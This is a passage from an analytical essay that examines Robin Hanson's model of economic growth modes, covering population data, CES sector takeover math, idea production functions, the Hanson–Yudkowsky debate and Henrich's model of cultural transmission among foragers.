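The population series also agree more closely than independent estimates should. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that Maddison had filled gaps with McEvedy and Jones's figures and relied heavily on them for every date before 1500. McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Roodman describes a consensus that formed as authors copied and adjusted earlier numbers, so that published totals rarely differ by more than 30%.

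### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

Radiocarbon dating provides evidence from outside these tables. People leave behind charcoal, bones and other remains that archaeologists can date, so a region with more people should produce more dated remains, once archaeologists correct for the decay of older material. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (2016), Jabran Zahid, Erick Robinson and Robert Kelly used this method on foragers who lived in what are now Wyoming and Colorado between about 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. The foragers' population grew by about 0.04% a year over the long run, about the same rate as European societies that were taking up farming in the same era.

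A growth rate of 0.04% a year means doubling about every 1,700 years. This rate is half Hanson's rate for farming and more than a hundred times his rate for foraging. Zahid and colleagues concluded that climate or human biology, rather than the way people got their food, had controlled long-term growth. If so, most of the jump that Hanson attributes to farming might reflect the end of the last ice age.

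Foragers cannot have grown by 0.04% a year for long, since 20,000 years at that rate would multiply a population about 3,000 times. Hanson could answer that the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado were filling land that people had only recently reached, or that their numbers were recovering after a bad period. Either answer is reasonable, since he claims only that the capacity to support people grew smoothly. But both make his claim very hard to test, because archaeologists can only find traces of people who actually lived.

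The radiocarbon rate of 0.04% a year also conflicts with the standard world totals. At that rate, the population would have grown from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to about 30 million in 5000 BC, but the standard totals put it at only about 5 million. Blaxter's figure for 5000 BC is about eight times higher than the others, and De Long mentions it as the single exception to the consensus. If there were roughly 40 million people in 5000 BC, growth would have been a little under 0.05% a year before that date and a little under 0.04% a year from then until 1345. The sharp transition that both of Hanson's fits place around 4800 BC would then disappear. Blaxter may well be wrong, but it is uncomfortable that a growth mode's starting date depends on one disputed number.

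In Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes the past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration. He considers it undisputed that the period since the Industrial Revolution is far shorter than the earlier ones and has by far the fastest growth. The evidence supports this, but it is weaker for a distinct farming era than for a distinct industrial one, and there is very little evidence about how growth changed over time among foragers.

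### Extrapolating to the next mode

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson treats past and future transitions as random draws from the same set of possibilities. In his preferred fit, farming grew about 250 times faster than foraging, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. For a third sample, he used the evolution of brains. The largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years, so the foraging economy grew about 150 times faster than brains. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three numbers gives his estimate of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode's doubling time.

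Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision comes from three numbers that happen to be similar, one of which compares an economy with the size of animals' brains.

The forecast of weeks rather than years also depends on leaving out the 58-year term, which Hanson couldn't explain. In the four-term fit, that term grows about 15 times faster than farming, and industry grows about 4 times faster again. If the next speed-up resembled the first of these, the world economy would double in one year, and if it resembled the second, in four years. Starting from today's doubling time of about 20 years instead of the fitted 6.3 would make every forecast doubling time about three times longer.

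To estimate when the next mode might arrive, Hanson assumed that each mode increases world product by a similar factor before another takes over. The preferred fit then gives 1976 or 1996, or 2072 if industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did. The four-term sum gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 using the brain growth comparison. If only an economy's growth while it is dominant is counted, the preferred fit gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

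Three of these dates, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when Hanson published them, so they could not be tested as forecasts. They implied that industry had already enlarged the world economy by a larger factor than the earlier modes used for comparison, which makes the assumption of similar factors doubtful. Of the later dates, only 2020 has passed, and the next is 2032. Industry was supposed to overtake the older economy in 2020, but growth in the years around then was well below what the model requires.

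To illustrate a transition, Hanson supposed that a new mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks began to affect growth noticeably in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In Overcoming Bias he turned this into a prediction that, within a century or so, the economy will take no more than five years to switch to doubling every month or faster. Nobody can show that this is wrong until about the end of this century, but such an abrupt change would be easy to recognise if it happened.

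## How does a faster-growing sector take over an economy?

A faster-growing sector makes up a slightly larger share of total output each year, until the whole economy grows at nearly the sector's own rate. With the doubling times of farming and industry, the takeover takes a century or two after the new sector reaches 1% of output. It can take much longer, or never happen, if the new sector's products are useful only alongside those of the old one.

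### Two sectors that don't affect each other

Suppose that an economy has an old sector with output x, which doubles every 900 years, and a new sector with output y, which doubles every 15. Their growth rates are 0.077% and 4.62% a year. Total output is x + y, and in a year it rises by 0.077% of x plus 4.62% of y. Dividing that increase by the total gives the growth rate of the whole economy:

growth = (x's share × 0.077%) + (y's share × 4.62%)

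The economy therefore grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share of output.

These shares change because the ratio y/x grows at the difference between the two rates, about 4.54% a year. When the new sector produces 1% of output, the ratio is 1 to 99, so it has to rise 99-fold before the two sectors produce equal output. That takes ln 99 / 0.0454, or about 101 years.

| New sector's share of output | Years from the 1% point | Growth of the total | Doubling time of the total |
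|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 before | 0.08% | 850 years |
| 1% | 0 | 0.12% | 566 years |
| 10% | 53 after | 0.53% | 130 years |
| 50% | 101 after | 2.35% | 30 years |
| 90% | 149 after | 4.17% | 17 years |
| 99% | 202 after | 4.58% | 15 years |

The new sector grows at the same rate in every row. If it started at a millionth of output, it would take about 200 years to reach 1%, and over that time the growth rate of the total would rise by less than 0.05 percentage points. Errors in the early population figures can easily be larger than this rise, so anyone who dated the new mode from world totals would put its start at least two centuries too late.

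Hanson therefore looked for activities that were already growing at industry's pace before the whole economy was. One candidate is the number of scientific journals, which began doubling every 15 years around 1750, when world product took roughly a century to double. But the number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every ten. With so many activities to choose from, it isn't surprising that one matches industry's pace.

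When a new sector grows much faster than the old one, it goes from 1% of output to half in about 6.6 of its own doublings, because it must grow about 99-fold to match the old sector, and 2 to the power 6.6 is about 99. Hanson estimates in IEEE Spectrum that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. Both took less time than the previous economy needed to double. In this simple model, the size of the speed-ups is enough to explain that, so it isn't a separate regularity. By the same rule, a mode that doubled every month would go from 1% of the economy to half in less than seven months.

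For farming, the rule gives about 5,700 years to grow from 1% of output to overtaking foraging. In Hanson's four-term fit, farming overtook foraging around 4700 BC, so it would have supplied 1% of output by about 10,400 BC, some 2,000 years before his rough date for the first farmers. If his dates for the first farmers and for farming overtaking foraging are both right, farmers must have multiplied faster at first than they did later.

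### How the sectors combine

Adding x and y assumes that the two sectors neither help nor hinder each other. Hanson's alternative is a CES combination:

W = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here W is world product, and a is a number that Hanson calls the CES power. If a is 1, W equals x + y. As a becomes very large, W approaches the larger of x and y, so growth speeds up abruptly when y overtakes x.

The growth rate of any quantity is the rate of change of its logarithm. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln W = (1/a) · ln(x^a + y^a). If x grows at rate g and y at rate h, then x^a grows at rate a·g and y^a at rate a·h. The factor of a cancels against 1/a, which leaves:

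growth of W = (x^a · g + y^a · h) / (x^a + y^a)

The economy's growth rate is still a weighted average of the two sectors' growth rates, but each sector's weight is now its share of x^a + y^a. If buyers pay each sector for what it adds to output, this weight is also the sector's share of total income. The ratio of the weights, (y/x)^a, grows at rate a·(h − g), so doubling the exponent a halves the takeover time.

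Economists usually describe the same thing with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − a), which measures how easily one input replaces another. The table assumes that the new sector grows much faster than the old one.

| CES power a | Elasticity | Doublings for the new sector's weight to go from 1% to half | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | outside the usual range | 2.8 | the faster rate |
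| 1 | infinite | 6.6 | the faster rate |
| 0.094 | 1.1 | about 70 | the faster rate |
| 0 (limit) | 1 | never | the average of the two rates |
| −1 | 0.5 | never | the slower rate |

### Hanson's estimates

Hanson's preferred fit gives a power of 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming. He explains this by saying that the two ways of life competed for land and labour. People can't hunt on land planted with wheat, so a region that mixes the two may produce less than the sum of what each could produce on its own. If each could produce the same amount on its own, a power of 2.4 makes their combined output only about 1.3 times that amount. The standard theory doesn't allow a power above 1, so 2.4 can't be interpreted as an elasticity in the ordinary way, but competition for land is a reasonable explanation for it.

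The high power is less certain than the explanation, because it is needed only if the transition was sharp, and the transition was not sharp if Blaxter's population estimate for 5000 BC is right. The mixed economies of southern Mesopotamia also suggest that farming and foraging could coexist for a long time.

For the change from farming to industry, the estimate is 0.094, which implies a very slow transition. Industry's weight would have reached 1% around 1570 and 50% in 2020, and would reach 99% only around 2470. Hanson suggests that better farming freed workers for industry, while industry gave farmers better technology. If a future mode doubled every 2.3 weeks and combined with industry in the same way, its weight would take about three years to rise from 1% to 50%. It would take 15 weeks if the two modes simply added together.

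Hanson describes industry as a complement to farming because a is below 1. Most economists would put the dividing line between complements and substitutes at an elasticity of substitution of 1, which corresponds to a = 0. By that standard, farming and industry are substitutes, though only just. The choice of dividing line matters because industry could not have taken over in this model if a had been below zero.

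Taking "farming" and "industry" literally also causes problems. When the paper was circulating on a mailing list in March 2000, Hal Finney asked whether agriculture really still produced more than industry, as the fit seemed to imply. In the May version, Hanson wrote that much of the non-farming economy would have to belong to the "old" mode. In addition, y doubles about 70 times between 1570 and 2020, which multiplies it by roughly 10^21, far more than any broad sector of the economy has grown.

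The transition may have been slow for the simpler reason that countries industrialised at different times. Britain industrialised long before Japan, and Japan before most of Asia. Even if each country switched quickly, the world total would speed up gradually. A single power fitted to world totals can't distinguish this from farming and industry helping each other.

### When the power is zero or less

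As a approaches zero, x^a and y^a both approach 1, so each sector has a weight of one half however large it becomes. The economy then grows at the average of the two sectors' growth rates, which is 2.35% in the example, and the transition is infinitely slow. Hanson also says the transition is infinitely slow at a = 0, but he mistakenly says that the combination becomes x·y, in which case the two rates would add up to 4.70%. The formula has no value at exactly zero, because it requires dividing by zero.

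John Pitchford works through the equivalent case for labour and capital in a chapter of *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (2004), edited by Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky. He makes the weights sum to one when the elasticity is 1, so doubling both inputs doubles output, whereas with x·y it would quadruple output. Hanson's mistake doesn't affect his estimates, because neither of his powers is zero.

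A negative power describes sectors that need each other. With a = −1, the formula becomes 1/(1/x + 1/y). If x and y are both 100, W is 50. Raising y to 10,000 increases W only to 99, and W can never reach 100 unless x grows. The faster sector's weight now shrinks as its output grows. Starting from equal weights, with the same doubling times of 900 and 15 years, its weight falls to 1% in 101 years and the economy's growth rate drops from 2.35% to 0.12%. The slower sector sets the long-run growth rate, so the faster one never takes over. Slow-growing sectors that other sectors depend on, or "weak links", could limit growth in an AI economy in the same way.

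Acemoglu and Guerrieri (2004), in *Capital Deepening and Non-Balanced Economic Growth*, found a similar dividing line in a model where labour and capital can move between sectors. The sector that relies more on capital tends to grow faster as the economy accumulates machines and buildings. Its products become cheaper, and some workers and capital leave for the slower sector. This movement can't close the growth gap completely, because without a gap the price would not have fallen and the workers and capital would have had no reason to move. The slower sector still determines the growth of the whole economy if the elasticity of substitution between the products is below 1, while the capital-intensive sector comes to dominate if it is above 1.

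Acemoglu and Guerrieri thought an elasticity below 1 was reasonable for a modern economy. In their model, this elasticity is below 1 whenever the elasticity between labour and capital is below 1, and many of the estimates they cite for the latter lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They didn't claim to have shown that their explanation was the correct one.

A new mode can overcome this obstacle by speeding up the old sector's growth. Industrial goods can't replace food, but tractors and fertiliser let a few farmers feed a large population. A CES combination with fixed growth rates leaves out this effect because its slow sector never speeds up.

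### A technology that waits until it pays

The new sector in these formulas is present from the beginning, even when it is too small to notice. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, describe an economy that ignores the new technology completely until it becomes profitable. (Gary Hansen and Robin Hanson are different economists.)

Hansen and Prescott's "Malthus to Solow" models an economy with two ways of making the same good. The "Malthus" technology resembles a family farm and uses labour, capital and a fixed amount of land. The "Solow" technology, named after the growth theorist Robert Solow, resembles a factory and uses only labour and capital. Hansen and Prescott chose the model's numbers to match English history before 1800 and industrial economies after the Second World War, so productivity rises by about 0.09% a year on farms and about 1.2% a year in factories.

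At first a factory would lose money, because its output would not cover wages and the cost of capital. Under Malthusian conditions, progress in farming increases the population but leaves wages unchanged, so the cost of running a factory stays constant while its potential productivity keeps rising. Eventually factories become profitable and people start to build them. In the version published in 2002, Hansen and Prescott still called the transition inevitable, provided that productivity keeps growing.

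In the 1998 simulation, farms' share of labour and capital falls below 1% within three 35-year generations, or 105 years. The new sector in the simple sum takes about 200 years to grow from 1% to 99% of the economy, although it grows much faster than factory productivity does in the simulation. Hansen and Prescott's transition is quicker because workers and capital leave the farms as soon as factories can pay them more, while the new sector in the simple sum can only build on its own small starting size.

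The model also predicts that land will lose importance. This roughly matches the United States, where the value of farmland fell from 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990. Hansen and Prescott cite England as evidence that wages were constant before industry, since real wages there in 1264 were about equal to their 1750 to 1800 average. Between 1410 and 1510, after the Black Death, population was about a third below its trend and wages were more than 50% above normal, as Malthus would have predicted. Maddison's estimates of rising incomes in Western Europe before 1820 are harder to reconcile with the model. Rising wages would have made factories more expensive to run and delayed the transition.

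A weaker part of Hansen and Prescott's theory is its unexplained assumption that factory technology improves for centuries before anyone builds a factory. Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that most improvements come from people who build and use things, so a technology improves more when it is used more. If so, an unused technology would hardly improve. Useful parts of it could still develop in other trades, as when clockmakers learn to cut accurate gears, but then the timing of the switch to factories would depend on those trades.

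The transition is inevitable only if nothing prevents people from adopting the technology. Hansen and Prescott suggest that institutions and policies may explain why England industrialised before China, even though China may have had more usable knowledge. Their model can therefore explain why factories appeared after a long delay, but not why they appeared in one country first.

### Economies that are too small

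Hanson also considers that the wait may be long because a mode needs an economy of some minimum size. A specialist who needs 10,000 customers can't make a living in an isolated village of 1,000, however much the villagers know. If a whole mode depends on such specialists, it can't begin until enough people are in contact. Growth would continue at the old rate until the economy reached the necessary size, and jump to the new rate soon afterwards. This would produce the rough steps in Hanson's graph of growth rates against world product.

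In Hansen and Prescott's model, even a small country would industrialise as soon as factories became profitable. Each factory is small compared with the economy, and doubling all the inputs only doubles the output, so a larger economy has no advantage.

Hanson also suggests that a larger economy may have more chances to discover a new mode. Suppose that every person has the same tiny chance each year of starting one. The chance of a new mode then depends on the total number of years that people have lived. For a population growing exponentially, this total is approximately the final population divided by the growth rate. The foraging era ended with 4 million people and had a doubling time of 230,000 years, which gives about 1.3 trillion person-years. Hanson attributes 7.5 doublings to farming, which would raise the population from 4 million to about 725 million. With a doubling time of 860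 years, the farming era contained about 0.9 trillion person-years.

These totals are close, as one would expect if the chance per person had stayed constant. But there are only two of them, and the forager total depends on very poor data. The calculation also shows that a faster-growing economy will usually be larger by the time someone discovers the next mode, because it spends fewer years at each size.

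For most of history there was no single world economy, so any threshold must have applied to regions. Britain industrialised before much larger countries, which makes a threshold in density or technology more plausible than one in size. We can always find a threshold that fits a past transition, but the idea would be more useful if we could use it to predict how large the economy must become before the next one.

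### Why fast-growing sectors usually slow down

New products and industries often grow much faster than the economy, but Hanson counts only two changes of mode since people began foraging. Suppose a sector produces 1% of output and doubles every two years, while the economy doubles every 22 years. At those rates, the sector would be as large as the entire economy in less than 15 years. Before then, either the sector has to slow down or the economy has to speed up, and the sector almost always slows down.

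A small sector can draw on everyone else for workers and customers. A sector with 1% of all workers can double its share by recruiting one in 99 of the others, while a sector with 40% would have to recruit two-thirds of them. Sales are limited in a similar way. Once most households own a washing machine, manufacturers mainly sell replacements.

Falling prices and diminishing returns also limit a sector's share of the economy. When Hanson wrote in 2000, computer hardware had been improving for decades with a doubling time of one to two years, yet the world economy had not accelerated to match. He later pointed out that someone who buys a computer twice as powerful as their last one may notice only a small improvement in word processing. If people don't buy much more of something as it gets cheaper, the sector's share of spending falls even while its output grows quickly. As long as AI companies'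 revenue is a small part of the economy, its fast growth is compatible with AI either taking over the economy or failing to.

Even a very large improvement in one small sector can do little for the whole economy. Hanson put manufacturing at less than 10% of American GDP in 2008. If manufacturing had become free and people had kept buying the same quantity of manufactured goods, the country could have moved manufacturing's resources elsewhere and produced about 11% more of everything else. That gain would have been large, but it would have happened only once. To raise the growth rate permanently, the sector would need to keep finding new uses for its products or make other sectors improve faster.

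Early farmers escaped most of these limits. They didn't have to recruit foragers, because their harvests fed children who became farmers, and they could expand onto land that foragers had used. They also ate what they grew, so they didn't need customers. They could therefore keep multiplying even after they outnumbered the foragers, as long as they could find more land or get more food from the land they had.

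## What would make something a new growth mode?

Most fast-growing sectors slow down before they change the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson thinks the few exceptions began with a meta-innovation, his term for an innovation that changes how fast other innovations accumulate. For example, a better way of spreading new tools and methods speeds up the improvement of ploughs, seeds, boats and everything else, whereas a better plough raises harvests only once. In Hanson's view, the first farmers were hardly better at getting food than their immediate ancestors, but they improved their methods much faster.

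This definition identifies a meta-innovation by its effect, so it doesn't help anyone recognise one before growth has sped up. After 2008 Hanson looked for a cause that all the changes of mode might share. He considered feedback loops, and later the spread of innovations.

### Feedback loops

If better machine tools help people make better engines, and better engines power better machine tools, both can improve quickly. In November 2008 Hanson wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out soon, and that no more than three in human history had greatly changed the world's growth rate. His post was part of a blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

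Hanson's example of a burst that ran out is the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood what computers would become, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool also needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

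In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson suggests that a new mode appears when something unblocks a feedback loop that used to be weak. But a plausible loop is weak evidence for a new mode, because such loops are easy to imagine. For instance, dense cities may produce more inventions, some of which may allow taller buildings and denser cities. If 2,000 things affect growth, about two million pairs of them might reinforce each other, yet Hanson counts only about five great accelerations since life began.

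Hanson uses this argument against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones. He favours a different loop, in which factories make substitutes for human workers as quickly as they already make other equipment. The argument also counts against this loop, although he can point to standard growth models in which it would produce very fast growth.

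### Hanson's list of causes

*What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (Hanson, 2022) attributes four great accelerations to better ways of spreading innovations rather than creating them. The last column quotes Hanson.

| Acceleration | Speed-up | Proposed cause | How sure he is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | from almost nothing | Reproduction spreads useful variations | "clearly" |
| Culture | about 120-fold | Proto-humans became good enough at copying useful behaviour | "somewhat clearly" |
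| Farming | about 240-fold | Denser, settled populations linked separate networks of travel, trade and conquest | "plausibly, though hardly surely" |
| Industry | about 60-fold | Distant experts shared techniques through mathematics and Latin, with help from fashion and noble aspirations | "least certain" |

Hanson is most confident about what caused the earliest accelerations, but the evidence on growth rates is best for the most recent period. None of the four accelerations has both a well-measured increase in growth rate and a well-established cause.

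He has also changed his mind about farming. In 2008 he thought people had gradually learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. By 2022 he thought settling down had mattered because it helped connect distant groups. In both years he attributed industry to networks of specialists, and in 2008 he added that such networks needed an economy of a certain size and density.

A reader of the 2022 post objected that creating and spreading innovations are hard to separate. Natural selection works because reproduction makes small errors, and people who copy a technique often alter it. This seems right, at least for natural selection, since perfect copying would spread the best existing variety and then produce nothing new. The reader also wanted to add better coordination as a separate kind of breakthrough, with examples from the first cells to villages, states and global markets.

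### Four tests for a new mode

Hanson's account suggests four tests that anyone can apply to a proposed mode:

1. The growth rate rises and stays higher. A new crop that feeds 20% more people enlarges a farming population once, after which it goes back to growing at 0.08% a year.
2. The faster growth reaches the whole economy. A sector that doubles every two years doesn't count while everything around it grows at the old rate.
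3. The faster growth lasts for many doublings. Hanson's eras of steady growth each contained roughly seven to twenty.
4. Something has removed a limit on creating, storing, copying or applying knowledge, and we can say which limit it was.

Reliable output figures would be enough to apply the tests of rate, reach and duration. A warmer climate could pass all three if it let people everywhere multiply faster for thousands of years. The knowledge test addresses the stronger claim that each era had its own way of learning.

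Industry has only recently met the test of duration. By Maddison's figures, world output doubled nearly six times between 1820 and 2001, and about once more since then. People living through a change of mode may therefore have to wait a long time to be sure of it. Seven doublings take 105 years if the economy doubles every 15 years, but seven months if it doubles every month.

### What would change in the production of ideas

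Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with an idea production function. Charles Jones used this form in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | the stock of knowledge |
| dA/dt | the knowledge that people add each year |
| L | the number of people looking for new ideas |
| δ | how productive they are, for given values of L and A |
| λ | how much extra people help: 1 if twice as many people find twice as much, less if they duplicate each other's work |
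| φ | how existing knowledge affects the search: above 0 if it makes new ideas easier to find, below 0 if the easy ideas are running out |

Hanson described the same influences in words, in a passage from IEEE Spectrum that Econlib (2008) quotes. Growth tends to slow as innovators use up the easy ideas, but tends to speed up because a larger economy can explore more ideas.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1). To apply this to farmers, suppose that everyone looks for ideas and that population is proportional to knowledge, as it roughly would be under Malthusian conditions. Then L = cA, where c is a constant, and the growth rate becomes:

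growth = δ · c^λ · A^(λ+φ−1)

If λ and φ add up to 1, the exponent on A is zero and growth is steady, as in one of Hanson's modes. If they add up to more than 1, growth speeds up continuously, as Kremer and Roodman believe. In practice, growth can look steady even if the sum isn't exactly 1. With a sum of 1.1, growth would have sped up by only about two-thirds over the 7.5 doublings of the farming era, and the early population figures are too poor for us to detect that.

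Hanson's explanation of farming fits this version of the equation well. Imagine 100 isolated valleys with equal populations, and let λ and φ both be 0.5. If people connect the valleys so that every idea reaches all of them, each valley benefits from 100 times as many inventors. Growth becomes 100^0.5, or ten, times faster, and it stays that fast. (Pooling what the valleys already know would also raise the level of knowledge once.)

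The full 240-fold speed-up is harder to explain. With the same values, it would take 57,600 isolated groups, or about 70 people per group for 4 million foragers. Groups that small could hardly have been isolated, since people need to find partners elsewhere. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, 240 groups of about 17,000 people would be enough, which is easier to believe. Nobody knows the right values for foragers, so the equation shows only that connection could have been enough to cause the speed-up.

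In an industrial economy, more knowledge no longer automatically means more people. Suppose that the number of researchers grows at its own steady rate, n, and that φ is below 1. Knowledge can then grow steadily only if the growth of L^λ exactly offsets the decline of A^(φ−1), which requires:

growth = λn / (1 − φ)

The productivity term, δ, does not affect the long-run growth rate. With λ and φ both at 0.5 and 2% more researchers each year, knowledge grows at 2% a year. If a new research tool made everyone ten times as productive, growth would jump to 20%, but it would fall below 10% within 12 years and below 4% within about 60. Eventually, knowledge would be 100 times greater than without the tool and would again be growing at 2%. By the test of rate, the tool would not begin a new mode. To change the growth rate permanently, it would have to alter λ, φ or the growth in the number of researchers.

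Machines that could replace researchers might alter the last of these, because factories can build machines much faster than families can raise children. A mode that began this way would pass the tests based on output, but it would remove a limit on the supply of workers, not directly a limit on knowledge.

The equation also casts doubt on one of Hanson's inferences. He says there has been almost no net meta-innovation outside the four great accelerations, because growth at other times was steady. But if λ and φ add to a little less than 1, the growth of farming societies should have slowed as they got larger. Gradual improvements in δ, from schools or better roads for example, could have kept it steady, so meta-innovation may have been happening all the time, just fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find.

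### Why writing and computing fail

Hanson lists sex, language, writing, and electronic computing and communication as apparent meta-innovations that did not change the growth rate when they arrived. He thinks they may have been necessary for later accelerations but not sufficient to cause them.

Writing easily passes the knowledge test, since it lets people store more knowledge than they can remember and send it to people they never meet. It did badly on the reach test, because few people could write for thousands of years. Hanson also argued in 2008 that what they wrote did little to help farming.

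The evidence rules out a large effect of writing on the growth rate, but not a small one. If writing had sped up growth as much as industry did, the early civilisations would have grown by nearly 5% a year, which would be obvious. But ordinary errors in the population estimates could hide a rise from 0.04% to 0.08% a year.

A reader in the forum discussion *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* questioned whether writing should have had an immediate effect. An invention that improves how people improve things may take a long time to affect output. That is reasonable, and the scientists who corresponded in Latin needed writing. But if we allow a delay of nearly 5,000 years, we can credit almost any ancient invention with the Industrial Revolution.

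Computing is easier to judge because the figures are better. World product grew faster between 1950 and 1973, when computers were rare, than it has since they became common. Computers may have prevented a worse slowdown, but they have not yet brought a higher growth rate.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2008, Hanson used the word "singularities" for the human brain, farming, industry and self-improving AI. Yudkowsky's main complaint, in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), was that this word put very different events in one group and so almost settled the argument in advance. Anyone who accepts the grouping has already partly accepted that the next case will resemble the others.

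Yudkowsky distinguished two ways of making a prediction. We can expect Socrates to die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because we know what the poison does to nerves and muscles. To predict what it would do to a creature with a different body, we need to know the mechanism. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of self-improving AI. People invented farming, writing and science with brains that stayed much the same, but an AI that redesigned itself would also change the mind doing the inventing. He therefore saw no reason why growth rates from the human past should still apply.

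Hanson answered that things can be alike for one purpose and different for another. A hammer is like other heavy objects if you are carrying it, and like other long pieces of metal if you hold it up in a thunderstorm. He said he had taken his categories from growth economics, where researchers had tested them for decades, rather than simply listing past events. In those terms, Yudkowsky's own scenario was familiar, since it described a largely self-contained system whose capacity depends on its knowledge and which suddenly grows faster because a feedback has become stronger.

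This is a good defence of comparing the events, but a weaker defence of the forecast. Economists have tested their growth models mainly on modern economies, and hardly at all on the origin of farming or of human culture. Hanson's rule was to test ideas where evidence is plentiful before applying them to questions far removed from that evidence. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have used that rule to predict the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do it well. He also gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the next change would not roughly follow the earlier pattern.

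Yudkowsky also objected that population is the wrong measure of farming's importance. He argued in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) that a hundred times as many people would probably not produce a hundred times as much useful thought, especially before writing. He thought farming mattered because it let people settle and trade regularly, and regular trade required records of debts, which led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses that let some people spend their whole lives on one subject, which he suspected was worth more than having a hundred farmers think about it occasionally.

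In the idea production function, if λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many people produce only ten times as many ideas. Population can even fall when a design improves. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a wolf that hunts 20% better but needs 10% more food. It would replace the older kind, and the same supply of prey would then support fewer wolves. Similarly, a society with better weapons might conquer its neighbours without making the world more populous.

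But Hanson wanted to predict how fast the economy would grow, and total output is the right measure for that, with population as its substitute in early periods. Yudkowsky's point is a stronger objection to the claim that each mode had its own way of handling knowledge, because we can't tell from a rise in population whether people were learning faster or had merely found a way to feed more children.

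Yudkowsky wanted to measure how quickly better designs replace worse ones, but he had no historical figures for this. Hanson tried to test his view anyway. He took it to mean that changes to the process of improvement itself should have the largest effects, so human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, followed by writing and science. Instead, culture, farming and industry had effects of similar size, and it seemed implausible that writing had caused farming. Yudkowsky said that he had not been thinking about farming and that Hanson had read too much into his argument. Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to speed up growth if past ones had not. Yudkowsky answered that such changes are rare, and that growth data alone cannot show what caused them. He called Hanson's modes "pure phenomenology", meaning that they describe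 what happened without explaining it.

### Causes chosen after the growth rates

That charge was largely fair in 2008. Hanson had estimated his growth rates by 2000, when he offered only a tentative suggestion about networks of specialists. In 2008 he still wrote in IEEE Spectrum, "Whatever may have been the key innovations behind these transitions", and in the debate he described his account as largely agnostic about them. He gave the list of four causes in 2022, and by then he had replaced his explanation of farming without changing his estimate of its growth rate.

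An explanation devised after the fact can be right, but it is easy to look back at any great change and find something that helped ideas spread. Language and writing are two of the clearest improvements in spreading ideas, yet Hanson lists both among the changes that failed to start a new growth mode. Someone who knew about the mechanisms but had never seen the growth figures would probably have predicted accelerations in the wrong places.

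A fairer test would use evidence that played no part in choosing the causes. If connections between distant groups caused the farming speed-up, isolated farming regions should have grown more slowly than regions with long-distance trade and equally good crops. If networks of experts caused industry, the trades those experts studied should have improved first. Archaeologists and historians can investigate both predictions.

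Hanson expects another great acceleration within about ten more doublings of the economy, probably from a new way to spread innovations. He estimates that ten doublings will take about 150 years, though at today's growth rate they would take more than 200. The causes he suggests include a new kind of language, the direct transfer of brain states, and better economic incentives to share innovations, but he says he doesn't know which it will be.

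The prediction casts doubt on his own best-known scenario, in which brain emulations do most of the work, because he had expected that economy to grow quickly mainly for reasons other than better diffusion. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* he still considers the scenario plausible, but his main doubt about it is this departure from the earlier pattern.

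## How did foragers accumulate knowledge?

Foragers built up knowledge mainly by copying skilled people and occasionally improving on what they copied. Over many generations, this produced cumulative culture, meaning know-how beyond what one person could invent alone. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives the example of the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, and small mistakes could spoil its flight.

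A young forager learning to make arrows watches several people and copies the one whose arrows fly best. Copying is imperfect, so most learners end up worse than the expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment. If the next generation copies those few, their improvement becomes the new starting point, even if nobody understands why it works. But if no learner matches the expert, the next generation has a worse example to copy.

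Humans copy very closely. Henrich's *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation* describes experiments in which children reproduced even movements that looked unnecessary, while most chimpanzees dropped them. Copying every step makes sense for a learner who can't tell which parts of a 14-step procedure matter. Henrich also mentions European explorers who starved, froze or poisoned themselves in places where a local teenager could have lived easily.

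### Henrich's model

Suppose that N people practise a skill, and that everyone in the next generation copies the best of them. The learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Henrich shows that average skill then changes in each generation by:

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

- N is the number of people who learn the skill from one another. It leaves out anyone who never practises the skill, but includes people in neighbouring groups if they meet often enough.
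- α is how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill.
- β is how widely the learners' results vary.
- 0.577 is Euler's constant. It appears because the average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577β above its peak.

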